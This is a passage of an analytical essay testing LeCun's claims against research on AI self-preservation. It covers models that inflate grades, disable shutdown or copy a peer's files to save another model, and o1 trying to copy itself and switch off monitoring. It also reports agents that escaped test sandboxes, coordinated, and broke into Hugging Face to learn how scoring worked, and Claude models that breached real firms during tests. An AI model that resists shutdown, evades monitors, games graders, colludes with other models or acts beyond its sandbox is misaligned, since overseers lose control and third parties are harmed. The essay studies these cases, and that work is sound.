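The measure's name is too strong, though. A model in the role of the new system has nothing to preserve, because it isn't yet in use. It is arguing for whichever side the prompt has put it on. The bias also fell when models had more room to reason before answering, from 86% to 42% in one small model, Qwen3-8B. If the bias came from models working out that survival is useful, more reasoning should have strengthened it. The bias looks much more like playing a part, but it would still be a nuisance for a company that asked its AI system whether to replace it.

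### Models that protect other models

Saving a different AI from shutdown doesn't help an agent with its task, and usually requires doing the task badly. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that all eight models they tested sometimes protected another model anyway. For example, a model had to grade another model's work, and an honest grade would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked it to protect the other model, and it had information only about the other model's existence and how well the two had worked together.

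Some models inflated the grades, and some changed a setting to disable the shutdown or copied the other model's files to a safe server. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the task, called the shutdown unethical and suggested that the other model deserved an appeal.

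The presence of another model also affected how some models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it had information about a peer and 1% when it didn't. Its task was no more urgent in the trials with a peer, so the usefulness of staying on to finish the task can't easily explain the difference. Gemini 3 Flash wrote in its reasoning that its shutdown would leave its peer without a partner.

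*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the original study's models, confirmed that they favoured their peers, especially good collaborators. The rates were less stable. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team couldn't reproduce their own figures either when they reran that model.

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. This made no significant difference across four models, so loyalty among machines is an unlikely explanation. People are often lenient with a colleague whose job is at risk, and the models may have learned this from human writing. Alternatively, they may have learned to avoid harm in safety training and applied that too broadly. Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know the cause.

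Whatever it is, these models acted on a goal that nobody gave them. So LeCun and Zador's claim that an AI will have only the goals we set is false for language models, although the goal in this case was closer to kindness than to a desire for power.

### How much the prompt pushes

Many of these tests put heavy pressure on the model, and the behavior tends to be less common without that pressure. In 2024, Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it discover that it would soon be replaced. According to Chin, o1 tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests. It tried to switch off a monitoring system in about 5% of tests with the strong wording and less than 1% without it.

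Hopman and colleagues (2026) studied self-preservation, resource-taking and attempts to protect a goal in more realistic settings. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, agents rarely did these things under ordinary conditions, but the rates were highly sensitive to phrases in the prompt that encouraged the agent to act independently. Kahn, describing what appears to be the same study, says that scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when the prompt no longer stressed the goal's importance, and that companies almost never write prompts that do stress it.

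This fits the idea that models preserve themselves to complete the task, since a model has more reason to protect a goal that the user has called all-important. It also fits the idea that models imitate characters, because such a prompt describes a certain sort of character. It doesn't fit the office tasks very well, because telling those agents that success was critical had no effect. Telling an agent that a job matters is perhaps different from telling it to pursue a goal above all else, but nobody has compared the two directly. The low rates come from the kind of prompts that companies normally write, but even a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 cases in a million runs.

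### What the escaped agents wanted

In July 2026, agents left their test environments on a scale that no laboratory experiment had suggested. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with some of the usual safeguards off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face and OpenAI.

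The agents were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI says attempts to look up solutions were a main cause of the incident. An independent investigation by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents were mostly after information about how the scoring worked (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Many could already produce the required answers by cheating, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had got them. The scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

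This is the kind of instrumental behaviour Omohundro described. The agents collected passwords, computing power and access, and some of them stopped their own tasks to gather whatever might help the group. Nothing in either account suggests that they wanted to rule anyone.

The agents don't seem to have cared much about survival either. About 1,200 agents joined the exchange of messages, and roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chance of passing, and a number crashed or ended their own runs to give the others information. An agent that put its own survival or score first would not have done this. Wijk and colleagues attribute the behavior partly to a general inclination to help peers, similar to what Potter and colleagues saw in their experiments.

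Misread instructions explain little of the attack. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task, and one noted that the user had asked it to attack the test program, not Hugging Face. That agent paused, and then another agent told it to go ahead. Training probably contributed more. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a reinforcement-learning run that helped produce the main model involved, and that the training then rewarded the cheating. This is the closest thing in the recent evidence to a direct observation of reinforcement learning strengthening a habit of seeking access.

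After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security exercises, as Moyo (2026) reported in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*. The models' task was to break into practice targets, but someone had left the internet connection open by mistake, and the models believed everything they could reach was part of the simulation. Anthropic called this a failure of containment and contrasted it with the OpenAI case, in which the models had forced their way out, according to Horne (2026) in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*. Misunderstanding explains the Claude models' behaviour much better than it explains that of OpenAI's models, although one Claude model did upload malware that ran on 15 real systems. In October, Anthropic disclosed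 that its agents had also meddled with government websites during testing, as Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

### LeCun's leaky sandboxes

LeCun's explanation is that the agents did what people asked and the sandboxes failed to contain them. He called the sandboxes "horribly designed" in an interview that Constantin (2026) covered in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*.

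He is right about the sandboxes. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what this meant. They repaired the affected system, which happened to erase the messages. The tests resumed, and within days the agents were communicating again. Anthropic's open connection was an even clearer mistake.

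His claim that the agents did what people asked fits Anthropic's case fairly well. It fits OpenAI's case only if doing what people asked means doing whatever the training rewarded. OpenAI had asked the agents to solve each task separately, in a particular way, and it describes what they did as misaligned with the goals of those tasks.

But if LeCun is right on both points, then agents with an ordinary assignment and no desire for power broke into two companies because doing so seemed useful for the assignment and the barriers were weak. Russell has been warning about this kind of behavior since his coffee robot example. LeCun's explanation is a good reply to anyone who thinks the agents wanted power for its own sake, but it doesn't weaken the instrumental argument.

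The agents also searched for leaks, told each other about them, and found new ones after engineers closed the old ones. The sandbox was not secure enough for these agents, though it would have been for earlier software, and sandboxes will presumably have to become more secure as agents improve.

### What the tests can say about planners

All of these agents are language models, which LeCun considers unsafe anyway. He can attribute the blackmail to imitation, and he may well be right about that test. The experiments bear more directly on his general claim that machines don't acquire unwanted motives unless someone builds them in, and they count against it. Nobody designed these models to protect their peers, and nobody at OpenAI wanted agents that would attack another company to pass a test.

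The results are harder to carry over to the planners he wants to build. A planner wouldn't mistake a shutdown warning for an escape room, or argue for its own side because the prompt had given it one. But it would choose actions that serve its objective far more consistently than a language model does. When the permitted route was blocked in the office tasks, agents took the forbidden shortcut in 18% of runs. A planner whose objective covered only the task would take it whenever its world model predicted a benefit. The language models mostly held back because they had learned from people, and from further training, not to raid another team's budget.

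So we can't use the low rates in realistic tests to predict what a planner would do. Its rate could be zero with a safeguard term that covered the shortcut, and close to 100% without one. The planners that LeCun and his colleagues have described so far push blocks, pick up cups and cross mazes, and none of those experiments included an off switch the planner could disable. Adding one to the maze, with and without a penalty for touching it, would test his claim much more directly than another study of chatbots.
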